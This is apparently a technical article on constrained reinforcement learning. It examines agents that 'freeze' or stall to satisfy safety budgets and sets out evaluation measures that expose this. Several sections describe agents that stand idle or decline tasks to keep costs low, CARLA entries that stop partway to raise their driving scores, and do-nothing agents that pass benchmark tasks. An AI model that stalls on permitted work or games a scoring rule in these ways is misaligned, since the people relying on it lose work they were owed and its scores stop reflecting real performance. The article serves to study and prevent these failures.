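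On a simulated four-legged robot, the share of training updates over budget fell from 38.7 percent with an ordinary multiplier to 6.7 percent. The reward was almost the same, so the improvement didn't come from freezing. It didn't come from a steadier multiplier either, since the multiplier's average change per update was more than ten times larger.

Acting before the budget is exceeded can still make a robot too cautious. With the default β of 0.1, the delivery example has only one balance point, where the robot takes the detour in 70 percent of episodes and stops in the rest. On average, it earns a reward of 4.2 and uses 14 of the 25 units in its budget. Lowering β to about 0.0053 moves the balance point to the best mixture. Yu and colleagues prove that such a β exists under certain assumptions, but calculating it requires knowing the optimal Lagrange multiplier in advance.

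## What benchmarks show about frozen policies

A trained agent that earns little reward and incurs little cost may have stopped, or it may be moving without getting anywhere. Benchmarks usually report average total reward and cost, which look much the same in both cases. Only a few studies also recorded where the agents went.

### Low energy use and few arrivals

In *Stochastic Minimum-Cost Reach-Avoid Reinforcement Learning*, Pan, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained simulated robots to reach a goal, avoid unsafe areas and use as little energy as possible. Cost in their tests means control effort, not harm, and can build up on every step. Their method, RAPCPO, requires a minimum probability of reaching the goal safely.

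Pan and colleagues compared it with several older methods, including Sauté, which gives the policy its remaining budget as an input, and CPPO, which limits the average cost of the worst trips. Both had fairly low costs. According to the researchers, these methods often kept costs low by failing the task and staying in "safe but unproductive regions".

| Task | Sauté: cost | Sauté: reached goal | CPPO: cost | CPPO: reached goal | RAPCPO: cost | RAPCPO: reached goal |
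|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal (robot on a floor with hazards) | 73.58 | 39% | 97.42 | 45% | 61.53 | 79% |
| FixedWing (aircraft) | 44.24 | 36% | 51.36 | 45% | 36.82 | 89% |
| Safety Hopper (one-legged robot) | 56.92 | 43% | 68.79 | 52% | 43.17 | 91% |
| Safety HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 51.36 | 35% | 57.17 | 37% | 42.65 | 78% |

The costs here are published, but the reach rates for Sauté and CPPO are estimates, because the paper shows them only in charts. They are estimated from the paper's average costs for successful trips, failed trips and all trips. For Sauté on PointGoal these are 60.97, 81.77 and 73.58, so about 39 percent of trips must have succeeded. The same calculation for RAPCPO comes within four percentage points of its published reach rates on all four tasks.

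On PointGoal, Sauté had the lowest cost of the older methods. The others had average costs between 97 and 236. Ranking by cost alone would therefore put Sauté ahead of methods that reached the goal about twice as often.

But the Sauté robots probably kept moving. On PointGoal the cost is three times the square of the control signal, so a robot that does nothing has a cost of zero. Sauté's failed trips had a higher cost than its successful ones. Random variation in the policy's actions may account for some of that control effort, but the robots seem to have wandered rather than stopped. In FixedWing the agent flies an aircraft, which can't stop in mid-air.

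The cost table also groups all failures, so a robot that hit a hazard counts the same as one that never got near the goal. Pan and colleagues' explanation is plausible, but for these two methods they report only low reach rates and costs, without movement traces.

Some of the failures may have been justified. The energy budget for the older methods was the average energy that RAPCPO used in its best runs. Sauté is designed to keep every trip within its budget, but a trip that starts far from the goal may need more than that average. In that case, giving up is the right decision under the rules Sauté had to follow.

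Pan and colleagues did describe near-standstill in another test, on Safety Hopper, where they varied *p*, the probability of safe arrival that RAPCPO must achieve. With *p* at zero, saving energy dominated and the robot became "near-stationary", with minimal cost and a very low reach rate. With *p* between 0.1 and 0.7, it reached the goal at a high rate for a moderate extra cost. Above 0.7, cost rose sharply and the reach rate hardly improved. Because the method and the task stayed the same throughout, the missing requirement to arrive convincingly explains the standstill.

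A weak learning signal can produce the same reach rate as a strict budget. Pan and colleagues also trained a version of RAPCPO whose reach-avoid estimate received useful feedback only when the robot arrived at the goal. This version reached the goal on 45 percent of PointGoal trips, the same as the estimated rate for CPPO. Using a signal that also varied along the way raised the rate to 78 percent, with the same task and cost. Robots that fail equally often may therefore need different fixes.

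### Tighter budgets in the 2024 forerunner

Pan and colleagues built on So, Ge and Fan (2024), in *Solving Minimum-Cost Reach Avoid using Reinforcement Learning*, who introduced a method called RC-PPO for the same kind of problem without random disturbances. Their comparison included several budgets. They took RC-PPO's average energy cost on each task and gave a rival method a budget of the full amount, a third of it or a tenth of it. The rival was the PID-controlled multiplier of Stooke and colleagues. (The paper calls it CPPO, an abbreviation that Pan and colleagues use for a different method.)

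One task was to swing a pendulum upright using a weak motor. Very small torques don't count against the budget, so leaving the pendulum hanging uses none of it. The rival got the pendulum upright on 67 percent of trials with the tightest budget and on every trial with the other two budgets.

The energy figures suggest that the looser budgets were not what allowed the policy to start working again. Under the two looser budgets, the rival used about six times as much energy as RC-PPO, whose consumption was used to set the budgets. The budgets apply to discounted cost, so they aren't exactly comparable with the energy figures, but the rival probably exceeded both. The test therefore can't show how large a budget the pendulum needed.

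Fixed penalties on cost had a stronger effect. With a penalty of 0.1 per unit of cost, two standard learning algorithms, PPO and SAC, always got the pendulum upright. With a penalty of 10, PPO succeeded on 31 percent of trials and SAC on 21 percent. So and colleagues attribute the low rates to the large penalty. They report that these agents missed the goal, but not whether the pendulum hung still or swung too weakly.

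The RC-PPO paper plots the pendulum's path under its method, which trains one policy for a range of cost limits. The policy saved energy and never got the pendulum upright when given a small limit, but got it upright quickly and used a lot of energy when given a large one. Because the same trained policy produced all the paths, differences between training runs can't explain the change.

In another comparison, agents received a reward only for reaching the goal, and all the older methods had very low reach rates on every task. Adding a reward for getting closer to the goal helped many of these methods, so some of their failures under the sparse reward came from too little feedback. A heavier safety penalty also tended to lower the reach rate in that setting.

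So and colleagues also give a small example in which a perfectly trained policy gives up on some trips. A robot starts half its trips at A and half at B. From A it can reach one goal with a cost of 10 and a reward of 10, or another with a cost of 20 and a reward of 20. From B it can reach a goal with a cost of 30 and a reward of 20, or give up with no cost and no reward. The budget allows an average cost of 20 per trip.

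If the robot always picks the cheapest route to a goal, it arrives every time, at an average cost of 20 and an average reward of 15. But the policy with the highest reward always takes the expensive goal from A and gives up on a third of its trips from B. It also costs 20, and it earns 16.67. (The paper prints 23.33, but its own figures give 16.67.)

Giving up is justified here if progress is measured by reward, but it is stalling if progress means arriving, because another policy with the same budget would arrive on every trip instead of five in six. A low reach rate in a budgeted benchmark may therefore result from the reward the designers chose, even when training has worked perfectly.

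### HASARD and its six visual tasks

The reach-avoid tests required some effort. *HASARD* (Tomilin, Fang and Pechenizkiy, 2025) presents a benchmark designed so that an agent can always avoid cost. This makes low scores easier to interpret, because the task never forces an agent to stand idle for an entire episode.

HASARD uses the engine of the shooting game Doom. The agent sees first-person images, and each of the six tasks has three difficulty levels. An episode lasts up to 60 seconds. In the main tests, Tomilin and colleagues trained every method five times for 500 million steps and averaged the results.

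The table gives the reward and then the cost on Level 1. PPO optimizes only reward, PPO-Lagrangian uses the ordinary multiplier, and PPO-PID uses the PID-controlled one. The costs of the last two methods cluster around 50 on three tasks and around 5 on the other three, which are presumably the budgets.

| Task | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden: deliver weapons without overloading | 9.68 / 109.30 | 7.51 / 52.41 | 8.99 / 49.79 |
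| Volcanic Venture: collect items without standing on lava | 51.64 / 172.93 | 42.40 / 52.00 | 45.23 / 50.53 |
| Remedy Rush: collect health items, not harmful ones | 50.78 / 52.44 | 36.37 / 5.25 | 38.19 / 4.90 |
| Collateral Damage: shoot targets, not bystanders | 78.61 / 41.06 | 29.09 / 5.61 | 43.27 / 5.03 |
| Precipice Plunge: descend a cave without long falls | 243.42 / 475.62 | 147.24 / 44.96 | 231.53 / 43.91 |
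| Detonator's Dilemma: blow up barrels without hurting anyone | 29.67 / 14.28 | 21.49 / 5.62 | 26.51 / 5.25 |

Neither budgeted method froze on this level. PPO-PID earned between 55 and 95 percent of PPO's reward, and PPO-Lagrangian between 37 and 82 percent. Both used most or all of their budgets, which an idle agent could not have done.

PPO-Lagrangian earned less reward than PPO-PID on all six tasks at about the same safety cost. On Collateral Damage, it hit a third fewer targets. The agent stayed active throughout but earned much less than the budget allowed, so low reward at full safety cost is a sign of poor learning or poor choices rather than freezing.

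Tomilin and colleagues also trained PPO-Lagrangian on Level 1 with one tighter and one looser budget. It stayed within every budget, but earned less reward under tighter ones. In some tasks, the reward changed out of proportion to the budget. The researchers show these results as training curves and don't say that any of these agents stopped moving.

Their heatmaps give more direct evidence. Each one shows where an agent went during its latest 1,000 episodes. On Remedy Rush, the PPO-PID agent first explored at random and bumped into walls. It then roamed the map and collected items with little regard for cost. Next it became cautious, restricting its movements to get below the budget. With further training, it spread out again and ended with a high reward within the budget. This sequence fits a multiplier that overshoots and then falls, although the heatmaps don't show the multiplier.

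A heatmap from the third level of Armament Burden shows an agent that stayed mostly near its starting area. The level adds acid pits and worthless items that weigh the agent down, and Tomilin and colleagues say these restrict its movement. The rewards make it hard to blame the safety budget. These are the results on the hardest level for three tasks, with an extra method, PPOCost, which simply subtracts cost from reward:

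| Task, Level 3 | PPO | PPOCost | PPO-Lagrangian | PPO-PID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 1.99 / 118.2 | 0.04 / 0.05 | 2.03 / 31.89 | 2.78 / 33.89 |
| Remedy Rush | 53.16 / 68.27 | 0.01 / 0.02 | 8.02 / 9.74 | 13.51 / 5.14 |
| Collateral Damage | 34.86 / 84.44 | 3.93 / 1.35 | 12.22 / 5.29 | 14.51 / 4.97 |

On Armament Burden, PPO ignored cost and still earned less reward than either method with a safety budget. Overloading slows the agent down, which probably hurt PPO. The PPO-PID agent kept to a small area, but it isn't clear that removing the budget would have helped it. On Remedy Rush, PPO earned four times as much as PPO-PID, so the safety budget made a large difference there.

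### Near-zero reward and near-zero cost

PPOCost earned a reward of 0.01 on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, at a cost of 0.02. That level starts with 80 harmful items and 10 of the smallest health items scattered over the map, and more keep appearing. An untrained agent that wandered around would walk over many of them and incur a higher cost. PPOCost's agent collected almost nothing of either kind in a full minute, which suggests that it hardly moved.

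Near-zero cost is as useful as near-zero reward for identifying a frozen policy. An untrained agent usually has low reward and substantial cost, whereas a frozen one has almost none of either. This works only in tasks where careless movement incurs cost, since a robot wandering around an empty hall would also have a cost of zero.

The price of cost can push an agent into this state. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPOCost on Level 1 with four prices per unit of cost. On Remedy Rush the results were:

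| Price per unit of cost | Reward | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 94.94 | 50.49 |
| 0.5 | 57.04 | 23.06 |
| 1 | 18.30 | 6.03 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.03 |

Armament Burden also fell to zero reward at a price of 2. On Precipice Plunge, doubling the price from 1 to 2 left the reward at about 200, because the agent can climb down the stairs without any damage and earns reward for every bit of depth. (These rewards don't match the scale of the main results, where PPO earned only 50.78 on Remedy Rush, so they are best compared with each other.)

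The strictest test in HASARD has a budget of zero and much harsher rules. A violation either ends the episode or wipes out most of the agent's progress. In Armament Burden, for example, an overloaded agent drops everything it is carrying. The results on Level 1, again as reward and cost, were:

| Task, budget of zero | PPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|
| Armament Burden | 13.97 / 0.70 | 0.01 / 0.00 |
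| Volcanic Venture | 15.47 / 1,410 | 1.15 / 12.49 |
| Remedy Rush | 18.09 / 8.28 | 0.01 / 0.19 |
| Collateral Damage | 10.12 / 9.40 | 0.15 / 0.54 |
| Precipice Plunge | 38.40 / 10.00 | 194.4 / 0.65 |
| Detonator's Dilemma | 3.73 / 12.52 | 0.03 / 0.13 |

Tomilin and colleagues conclude that PPO-Lagrangian and PPOCost became too cautious, "as evidenced by their near-zero rewards". They publish no heatmaps for this test, so the inactivity is only inferred from the rewards. An agent that breaks a rule in its first second also gets no reward in this test, which could be another explanation for the near-zero rewards.

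Stalling is the best explanation for PPO-Lagrangian's result on Armament Burden. Its agents delivered almost nothing, and they did not break the rule, since each overload costs 10 and their average cost was 0.00. Useful work was possible with almost no violations. PPO earned 13.97 at an average cost of 0.70, and PPOCost earned 5.19 at a cost of 0.03. PPO received no cost signal but still learned to leave heavy weapons alone, because overloading lost it everything it carried.

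On Precipice Plunge, PPO-Lagrangian earned more reward with a safety budget of zero than with the normal one (194.4 versus 147.24). PPO jumped at the start and ended its episodes early, while PPO-Lagrangian learned to walk to the bottom. So a zero budget doesn't always freeze an agent. It may be far less of a problem when the first careful step earns reward, as on a staircase, than when the agent has to find a weapon and carry it back before getting any reward.

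### Freezing or failure to learn

A near-zero score can also come from a training fault, such as the learning-rate error that ruined a navigation policy in *Reachability-Aware Diffusion Policy Optimization*. Someone who saw only the final return might have called that policy frozen and loosened its safety budget, when the fix was to correct the learning rate.

HASARD contains a less obvious case, in which Tomilin and colleagues also combined the PID-controlled multiplier with TRPO, an older learning algorithm. On the first level of Armament Burden, this combination scored 0.36 at a cost of 8.18, while PPO-PID scored 8.99 and used its whole budget of about 50. TRPO can learn the task, since it scored 7.24 without a budget and 4.06 with an ordinary multiplier. The agent may have frozen, or the controller's settings may not have suited TRPO. The scores don't show which, and no movement trace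 is available.

Harder controls can also lower the reward. PPO-Lagrangian's reward on Precipice Plunge dropped from 147.24 to 40.84 when it had the game's full set of 864 button combinations plus two continuous aiming controls. The budget was unchanged and every earlier action was still available in some form, so most of the loss must come from the harder learning problem.

Movement traces are the most direct evidence of freezing. A heatmap shows whether the agent left its starting area, but it takes a record of position over time to reliably distinguish an agent that stands still from one that paces in a corner. Neither would help in Collateral Damage, because the agent is fixed to one spot. An idle agent there is one that doesn't shoot, so the equivalent record is the number of rockets it fires, which could reach about 260 per episode at one rocket every eight frames.

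Researchers can calculate **idle share**, the fraction of steps without a move or an attempt, from a trace and average it over many episodes, but they need a comparison to interpret it. On the harder levels of Remedy Rush, the lights go out periodically, and Tomilin and colleagues list standing still in the dark as a sensible strategy, so a good agent may be idle for part of every episode. An idle share of 30 percent might be fine on those levels but a sign of trouble on Level 1, where the lights stay on.

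Results should also be reported separately for each training run, because averaging them can hide freezing. An average reward of 8 over five runs could come from five mediocre agents, or from one agent that scored 40 and four that never moved.

Retraining with a looser budget tests whether the budget caused the stalling. If the agent starts doing the task again, the budget or the way training enforced it was probably holding it back. If it still earns no reward with the budget removed, something else is wrong. Everything except the budget has to stay the same, including the learning rate, the length of training and the rules of the task. HASARD's zero-budget test comes close to this comparison. PPO and PPO-Lagrangian used the same settings under the same harsh rules, and PPO earned 18.09 on Remedy Rush while PPO-Lagrangian earned 0.01. The learning algorithm could evidently handle the task,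 so the likely cause of the low score is the way PPO-Lagrangian handles cost.

Even this test doesn't show whether the original budget was too small or the agent was wasting it. If the budget limits average safety cost across episodes and standing still incurs no cost, a simple calculation can help. Suppose an agent earns a reward of 40 at a cost of 10, and a second agent trained with a budget of 5 earns only 8. Running the first agent on every other episode and standing still on the rest would earn 20 at a cost of 5, so the second agent is stalling. In general, halving the budget should never reduce the reward by more than half, so a sweep over budgets in which reward falls faster than that reveals stalling without further training.

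Finding a better policy within the same budget is just as conclusive. Tomilin and colleagues trained PPO-PID for 300 million steps on the hardest level of Remedy Rush, and it earned a reward of 6.65 at a cost of 3.89. They trained another agent for 100 million steps on each of the three levels in turn. On the hardest level, it earned 18.82 at a cost of 4.90, within the budget of about 5. The first agent could have earned almost three times as much without exceeding its budget. On Collateral Damage, the same change in training raised the reward from 11.46 to 15.32 at almost the same cost.

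## Which task measures to report beside the safety bound

Engineers can report better measures than total reward and total cost by recording data that an ordinary test already produces.

A hypothetical test gives three robots the same 300 trips across a busy square, with a limit of 60 seconds (600 steps) per trip. One runs the *always-stop baseline*, a controller that never attempts the task. The cautious robot crosses on 20 trips, when it judges the crowd thin, and stands still on the other 280. The busy robot sets off every time. The loss on each step is 1 if the robot is too close to somebody and 0 otherwise, and nobody approaches a robot that is standing still.

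| Measure | Always-stop baseline | Cautious robot | Busy robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trips completed within 60 seconds | 0% | 6.7% | 90% |
| Trips ended by a collision | 0% | 0% | 1% |
| Trips ended by the time limit | 100% | 93.3% | 9% |
| Average time, completed trips only | none | 18 s | 25 s |
| Average time, unfinished trips counted as 60 s | 60 s | 57.2 s | 28.5 s |
| Idle share | 100% | 98% | 25% |
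| Average loss per step | 0 | 0.00023 | 0.0064 |
| Loss per completed trip | undefined | 2 | 2 |

The cautious robot has fewer collisions, a lower loss per step and a shorter average time over completed trips than the busy one, but it failed to deliver on 280 of 300 trips. Someone who saw only the rows for the first three measures would choose the cautious robot.

A full report gives every row for both the robot under test and the always-stop baseline. The engineer should write down the time limit and the definitions of arrival and loss before the test, because anyone who sets them afterwards can choose them to make the results look better.

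### Completion within a deadline

Completion is the share of all assigned trips on which the robot reaches its goal before the deadline. It is the most direct check for stalling, but only if the engineer counts the trips the robot declined. The cautious robot completed every trip it attempted, so leaving out the declined trips would give it a completion rate of 100%.

A loose definition of arrival can also inflate the figure. *On Evaluation of Embodied Navigation Agents* (Anderson, Chang and colleagues, 2018) gives the recommendations of a working group on navigation research. It counts a trip as a success only if the robot signals that it has finished and is then close to the goal, by default within twice its own width. It measures that distance along a path the robot could take, since a goal just behind a wall may be a long way off. *A Comprehensive Survey and Systematic Real-World Evaluation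 of Embodied Vision-and-Language Navigation* (2026), which covers robots that follow directions in ordinary language, gives a typical threshold of three metres. A robot that starts two metres from its goal can meet that threshold without moving.

The deadline should come from the task, such as how long a customer will wait for a delivery. Pan and colleagues define safe arrival as reaching the goal after any finite time without first entering an unsafe state. This works for their mathematics, but a robot scored this way would get full credit however late it arrived. A tight deadline can fail robots that had good reason to wait, while a generous one can pass robots that are needlessly slow. Reporting completion at two deadlines, say 60 and 120 seconds, helps to distinguish robots that are late from those that are stuck.

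### Collisions, timeouts and takeovers

*SocNavBench* (2021), a simulation framework for testing robots among pedestrians, counts a trip as successful only if the robot reaches its goal without hitting a pedestrian. It sorts the failures into timeouts, collisions with pedestrians and collisions with the surroundings. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, the rules of a public contest in a driving simulator, provide separate log entries for each type of collision, for routes that took too long and for cars that did nothing for 180 simulated seconds.

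A short time limit can cause would-be collisions to be counted as timeouts. If the busy robot tends to hit people near the end of its crossing, a 15-second limit would end those trips before the collisions happened. Tests on a real square also need a category for trips on which a human took over. Otherwise, if a minder takes the controls just before each collision, the results will show no collisions and no sign that the minder prevented them.

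### Time to completion with unfinished trips kept in

Crowd tests often average travel time over successful trips only, as Yao and colleagues, *SoNIC* (2024) and *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* (2026) all do. A robot can then improve its average by giving up on slow trips. The cautious robot averages 18 seconds over 20 easy crossings, while the busy robot's 25-second average includes crossings in thick crowds that the cautious one never tried.

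The simplest correction is to count every unfinished trip as taking the full time limit. In the table, this raises the cautious robot's average to 57.2 seconds and the busy robot's to 28.5. In Yao and colleagues' results, where the limit is 50 seconds, it raises the safer robot's average from 17.5 to 18.5 seconds and the faster robot's from 12.9 to 15.6. The gap between them shrinks from 4.6 to 2.9 seconds.

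Trips that end in a collision should also count as taking the full time limit. If the engineer recorded the time of impact instead, a robot that crashed after five seconds would look fast.

The corrected average still depends on the time limit, because a stuck robot adds 60 seconds under one limit and 120 under another. Graphing the share of all trips completed by each point in time avoids this problem. The cautious robot's line would level off at 6.7 percent, and a longer limit would not change the part already drawn.

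Some measures make more sense when calculated only on successful trips. *Towards Socially Compliant Navigation in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Proxemics-Based Reward Modeling* (2026) restricts its comfort measures, such as the closest distance to a person, to those trips because failed ones are often shorter and end abruptly. But the cautious robot's comfort scores would then come from only 20 crossings that it chose to make, so the report should give the number of trips behind each average.

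### Idle share and lack of progress

Idle share shows hesitation on trips that still end in time. To calculate it, the engineer must choose a speed below which the robot counts as standing still. *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* (2023) suggests a similar measure, *stalled time*.

A robot can avoid being counted as idle without making progress. With a threshold of 0.05 metres per second, a robot that creeps along at 0.06 is never counted as idle, and neither is one that paces back and forth. The same guidelines therefore suggest counting *failures to progress*, periods when the robot gets no closer to its goal. The engineer should also measure this distance along a usable path, because otherwise a sensible detour around a building would count as a failure.

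A low idle share isn't always better either, since many of the busy robot's pauses may have been justified waiting.

### Why the denominator matters

Suppose a robot takes 100 steps to cross the square and has a loss of 1 on ten of them. Its loss rate is 10 percent, twice a target of 5 percent. If it first stands still for 100 steps, the rate drops to 5 percent and the robot meets the target. People in the square are no safer, since each crossing still brings ten steps of loss.

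Loss per completed trip divides the total loss by the number of completed trips, so a robot cannot lower it by waiting. In the table, both robots have a loss of 2 per completed trip, and the cautious robot's loss per step is almost 30 times lower than the busy robot's only because it spends more time standing still.

Several common crowd measures use steps as the denominator. Yao and colleagues report the share of steps on which the robot intrudes on positions people are about to occupy. *End-to-End Safe Social Navigation via Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Perception* reports the share of the journey the robot spends more than half a metre from everyone. A robot can improve both figures by waiting for a long time in an empty corner.

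Loss per completed trip has to include the loss from failed trips. Suppose each collision counts as 1, and a robot hits somebody on half its trips and completes the rest cleanly. Its loss per completed trip is 1, but leaving out the failed trips would make it zero.

A robot can lower its loss per completed trip by skipping hard trips, so the figure means little without the completion rate. An engineer can also lower it by splitting one delivery into several short trips. CARLA reports infractions per kilometre, which splitting doesn't affect, but driving on a long empty road lowers that figure. Loss per completed trip is undefined for a robot that completes no trips, and reporting it as zero would put that robot at the top of the ranking.

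### How many crossings lie behind a clean record

The cautious robot had no collisions in 300 trips. If every trip has the same chance *p* of a collision and the trips are independent, the chance of *n* trips without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5 percent:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

With 300 crossings and no collision, the bound is 1.0 percent. But the cautious robot crossed only 20 times, so its bound per crossing is 13.9 percent. At that rate, 300 crossings would produce about 42 collisions. The 1 percent bound is still correct for a random trip by this robot, which stays parked most of the time, but it doesn't apply to a crossing.

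The busy robot had three collisions in 300 crossings, which gives an upper bound of about 2.6 percent. So the test rules out a high collision rate more firmly for the busy robot than for the cautious one, even though the cautious robot hit nobody. The cautious robot also chose when to cross, so its 13.9 percent bound applies only to crossings like those 20, and its collision rate could be higher at rush hour.

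Independence is a strong assumption for crowds. Suppose the 300 crossings took place on 15 afternoons, 20 on each, and, in the extreme case, all crossings on the same afternoon had the same outcome. The engineer then has 15 independent results, and the upper bound rises from 1 percent to 18 percent.

### What the always-stop baseline can score

Some tests count tasks as completed even when the controller does nothing. τ-bench, a test of AI agents that handle customer requests under a company's rules, mainly checks whether the company's database ends up in the right state. When the agent should refuse a refund, the database should stay unchanged, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38 percent of the airline tasks and 6 percent of the retail tasks. *The Double Measurement Confound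 in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports that it passes 5 of the 115 retail tasks, or 4.3 percent.

An agent that scores 45 percent on the airline tasks might therefore be barely better than one that does nothing. If it passed every task that the do-nothing agent passes, it succeeded on only 11 percent of the tasks that require action. If it failed all the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, it succeeded on 73 percent of those that require action. Reporting separate scores for the two groups shows how well the agent does when it has to act.

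In a crowd test, the always-stop baseline identifies trips that start inside the arrival radius and measures the loss a robot incurs while standing still. It should start from the same places as the robot under test, because an engineer could make any robot look safe by comparing it with one parked in a doorway. A robot that completes only one trip in 100 still beats the baseline on completion, so beating it on that measure means little.

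### Three joint measures

Researchers often combine safety and task performance in one number. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, trained robots with a separate recovery policy that takes over when a violation looks likely. They compared methods by a ratio of totals over the whole of training, with 1 added to each total to avoid division by zero:

ratio = (successes + 1) / (violations + 1)

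Anderson and colleagues recommend *success weighted by path length*, or SPL. A failed trip scores 0, and a successful one scores the length of the shortest path divided by the length of the path taken. A robot that always arrives but takes routes twice as long as necessary averages 0.5.

*ST-WebAgentBench* (Levy, Wiesel and colleagues, 2024) tests AI agents that operate business software through a web browser under rules such as asking before deleting a record. Its *completion under policy* is the share of tasks that the agent completes without breaking any rule. *HarmonyGuard* (2025) lists this measure next to a compliance rate, the share of tasks on which the agent broke no rule, whether or not it completed them.

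The table shows these measures for four imaginary robots that make 100 trips each. A collision counts as a violation here but doesn't end the trip, and every robot takes the shortest path unless otherwise noted in the table.

| Robot | Success-to-violation ratio | SPL | Completion under policy | Compliance rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never moves | 1 | 0 | 0% | 100% |
| Always arrives, hits somebody on every trip | 1 | 1.0 | 0% | 0% |
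| Always arrives, hits somebody on 15 trips | 6.3 | 1.0 | 85% | 85% |
| Arrives on 80 trips by paths 25% longer, hits nobody | 81 | 0.64 | 80% | 100% |

The success-to-violation ratio, calculated after adding one to each count, is the same for a robot that never moves and one that completes every trip but hits somebody each time. In the tests by Thananjeyan and colleagues, a violation ended the episode, so a robot could not do both on the same trip. Even so, 50 successes and 50 violations would give a ratio of 1, and any robot with more violations than successes would score below one that never moves. The ratio also grows with the length of the test. Without violations, ten successes give 11 and a thousand give 1,001. Thananjeyan and colleagues tuned every method to maximise this ratio, but they also published the separate counts, which let readers distinguish these cases.

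SPL penalises the parked robot but doesn't count collisions, which Anderson and colleagues list only as an optional extra measure. The most dangerous robot in the table gets a perfect score, while the safe one loses points for its detours. *ObjectNav Revisited* (2020) points out that SPL doesn't penalise turning in place either. A robot could stand still for an hour, drive straight to its goal and score 1. *Success Weighted by Completion Time* (2021) fixes this by replacing path length with completion time, but a robot that hits people to save time would still score well.

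Completion under policy is the best of the three. Levy and colleagues argue that it penalises both excessive caution and recklessness. It does give 0 to both extremes, so a score of 0 doesn't show which kind of failure occurred. It also ranks the robot that hits 15 people above the one that hits nobody, because a trip that ends in a safe timeout counts the same as one with a collision.

A controller can meet a safety bound by doing nothing, and reporting completion and compliance beside the bound makes up for this. In Levy and colleagues' tests, three agents completed 24.3 percent of tasks on average, but only 15.0 percent without breaking a rule, so about 38 percent of completed tasks involved a violation. In *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), which tests agents on customer-management software, agents broke no prohibition on 91.2 percent of the 165 tasks that had one, but fully succeeded on only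 66.8 percent. They therefore failed 24.4 percent of the tasks without breaking a prohibition.

### A driving score that rewarded stopping early

A joint measure of task progress and safety can give a parked car a score of zero and still reward stopping partway. The driving score on CARLA's leaderboard is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor. Under the old rules, described in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, the factor started at 1 and every infraction multiplied it by a number below 1, so a car could score higher by stopping partway than by finishing the route with more infractions.

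Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out when stopping pays. If infractions occur at a steady rate, each kilometre multiplies the penalty factor by some number *I*. A car that completes a fraction *x* of an *L*-kilometre route then has an expected score of about

100 × x × I^(xL).

They estimated *I* at 0.43 for their own driving model, on routes averaging 10.3 kilometres. By this formula, finishing the route scores about 0.02, while stopping after 1.2 kilometres scores 4.2. When they programmed the car to stop after 1.5 kilometres, its average score rose from 0.96 to 5.10 and its route completion fell from 68.5 to 11.5 percent.

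Zimmerlin and colleagues list leading entries from the official test, none of which completed more than 18.1 percent of the route on average. They infer that all of these entries stopped early in some form, deliberately or not. Some may have got stuck.

CARLA acknowledged that entrants had worked out the best moment to stop, and has used a new formula since March 2025. The penalty factor is now 1 / (1 + the weighted number of infractions), with a weight of 1 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.4 for running a red light. If infractions occur at a steady rate, the score now keeps rising until the end of the route.

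A controller can still score better by stopping when the danger lies near the end of the route. A car that has completed 90 percent of its route without an infraction has a score of 90. Finishing raises this to 100, or lowers it to 50 if the car hits a pedestrian on the way. Stopping gives the higher expected score whenever the chance of that collision is above 20 percent. Stopping may be the right decision, but the car would also score 90 if there were a safe way through and it had missed it.

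### A curve of completion against the safety budget

Combining safety and task progress into a single score requires deciding how much progress offsets a given amount of harm. Under CARLA's current formula, a car that finishes its route and hits one pedestrian scores 50, the same as a car that stops halfway with no infractions, though few people would call those two drives equally good.

Plotting task completion against safety loss avoids having to set an exchange rate between them. The engineer tunes or trains the controller at several safety budgets and plots completion within the deadline against the robot's measured loss, which can be above or below the budget. The same graph shows the always-stop baseline, at zero completion and the loss it incurs at rest. Anderson and colleagues suggest a similar profile for another kind of budget, the distance a robot may explore before its test.

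Here are invented results for two controllers that use their whole budgets:

| Safety budget (collisions per 100 trips) | Controller A completes | Controller B completes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 45% |
| 5 | 85% | 65% |
| 10 | 95% | 70% |

A would do better than B in a test at a budget of 5 or 10, but worse at 1. If a parked robot has no collisions, the curve also shows stalling wherever completion falls by a larger factor than the budget. When the budget drops from 5 to 1, a fifth of its earlier value, A's completion falls to a seventeenth, so A is stalling at 1.

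A delivery company has to deploy one controller at one budget. It can't get that budget from the curve or any other measurement, because the budget depends on how much risk people in the square should have to accept. Combining safety and task performance into a single score only hides the choice in the weights. It is better to set the budget first, as in OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019), a set of test environments for constrained reinforcement learning. The designer picks an acceptable collision rate, then trains the controller to perform as well as possible within it. In the example, a company that accepts one collision per 100 trips should deploy B. If the city later allows five, the company can read the new answer off the curve without another test.

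Contest organisers who need a ranking can also announce the safety budget before anyone enters, then use task completion to rank the entries that meet it.

The practical drawback of testing at several budgets is the number of runs it takes. Zimmerlin and colleagues saw identical agents' scores differ by more than one point between submissions to a leaderboard where the best entry they list scored 6.9, so small gaps between two curves may be chance. An engineer who has time for 900 crossings should run 300 at the intended budget, 300 at half of it and 300 at double. Ten budgets would get only 90 crossings each, and even with no safety violations in 90 crossings, the upper bound on the violation rate is above 3 percent.

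## Which regret measure to report

Regret is how far a controller's performance falls short of a stated comparison controller's, so changing the comparison can greatly change the figure. In the test of 300 trips, the cautious robot completed 20 and the busy robot completed 270. The cautious robot's regret is 250 trips against the busy robot and −20 trips against the always-stop baseline, which completes none. Readers therefore learn almost nothing from "regret was low" unless they also know which comparison was used.

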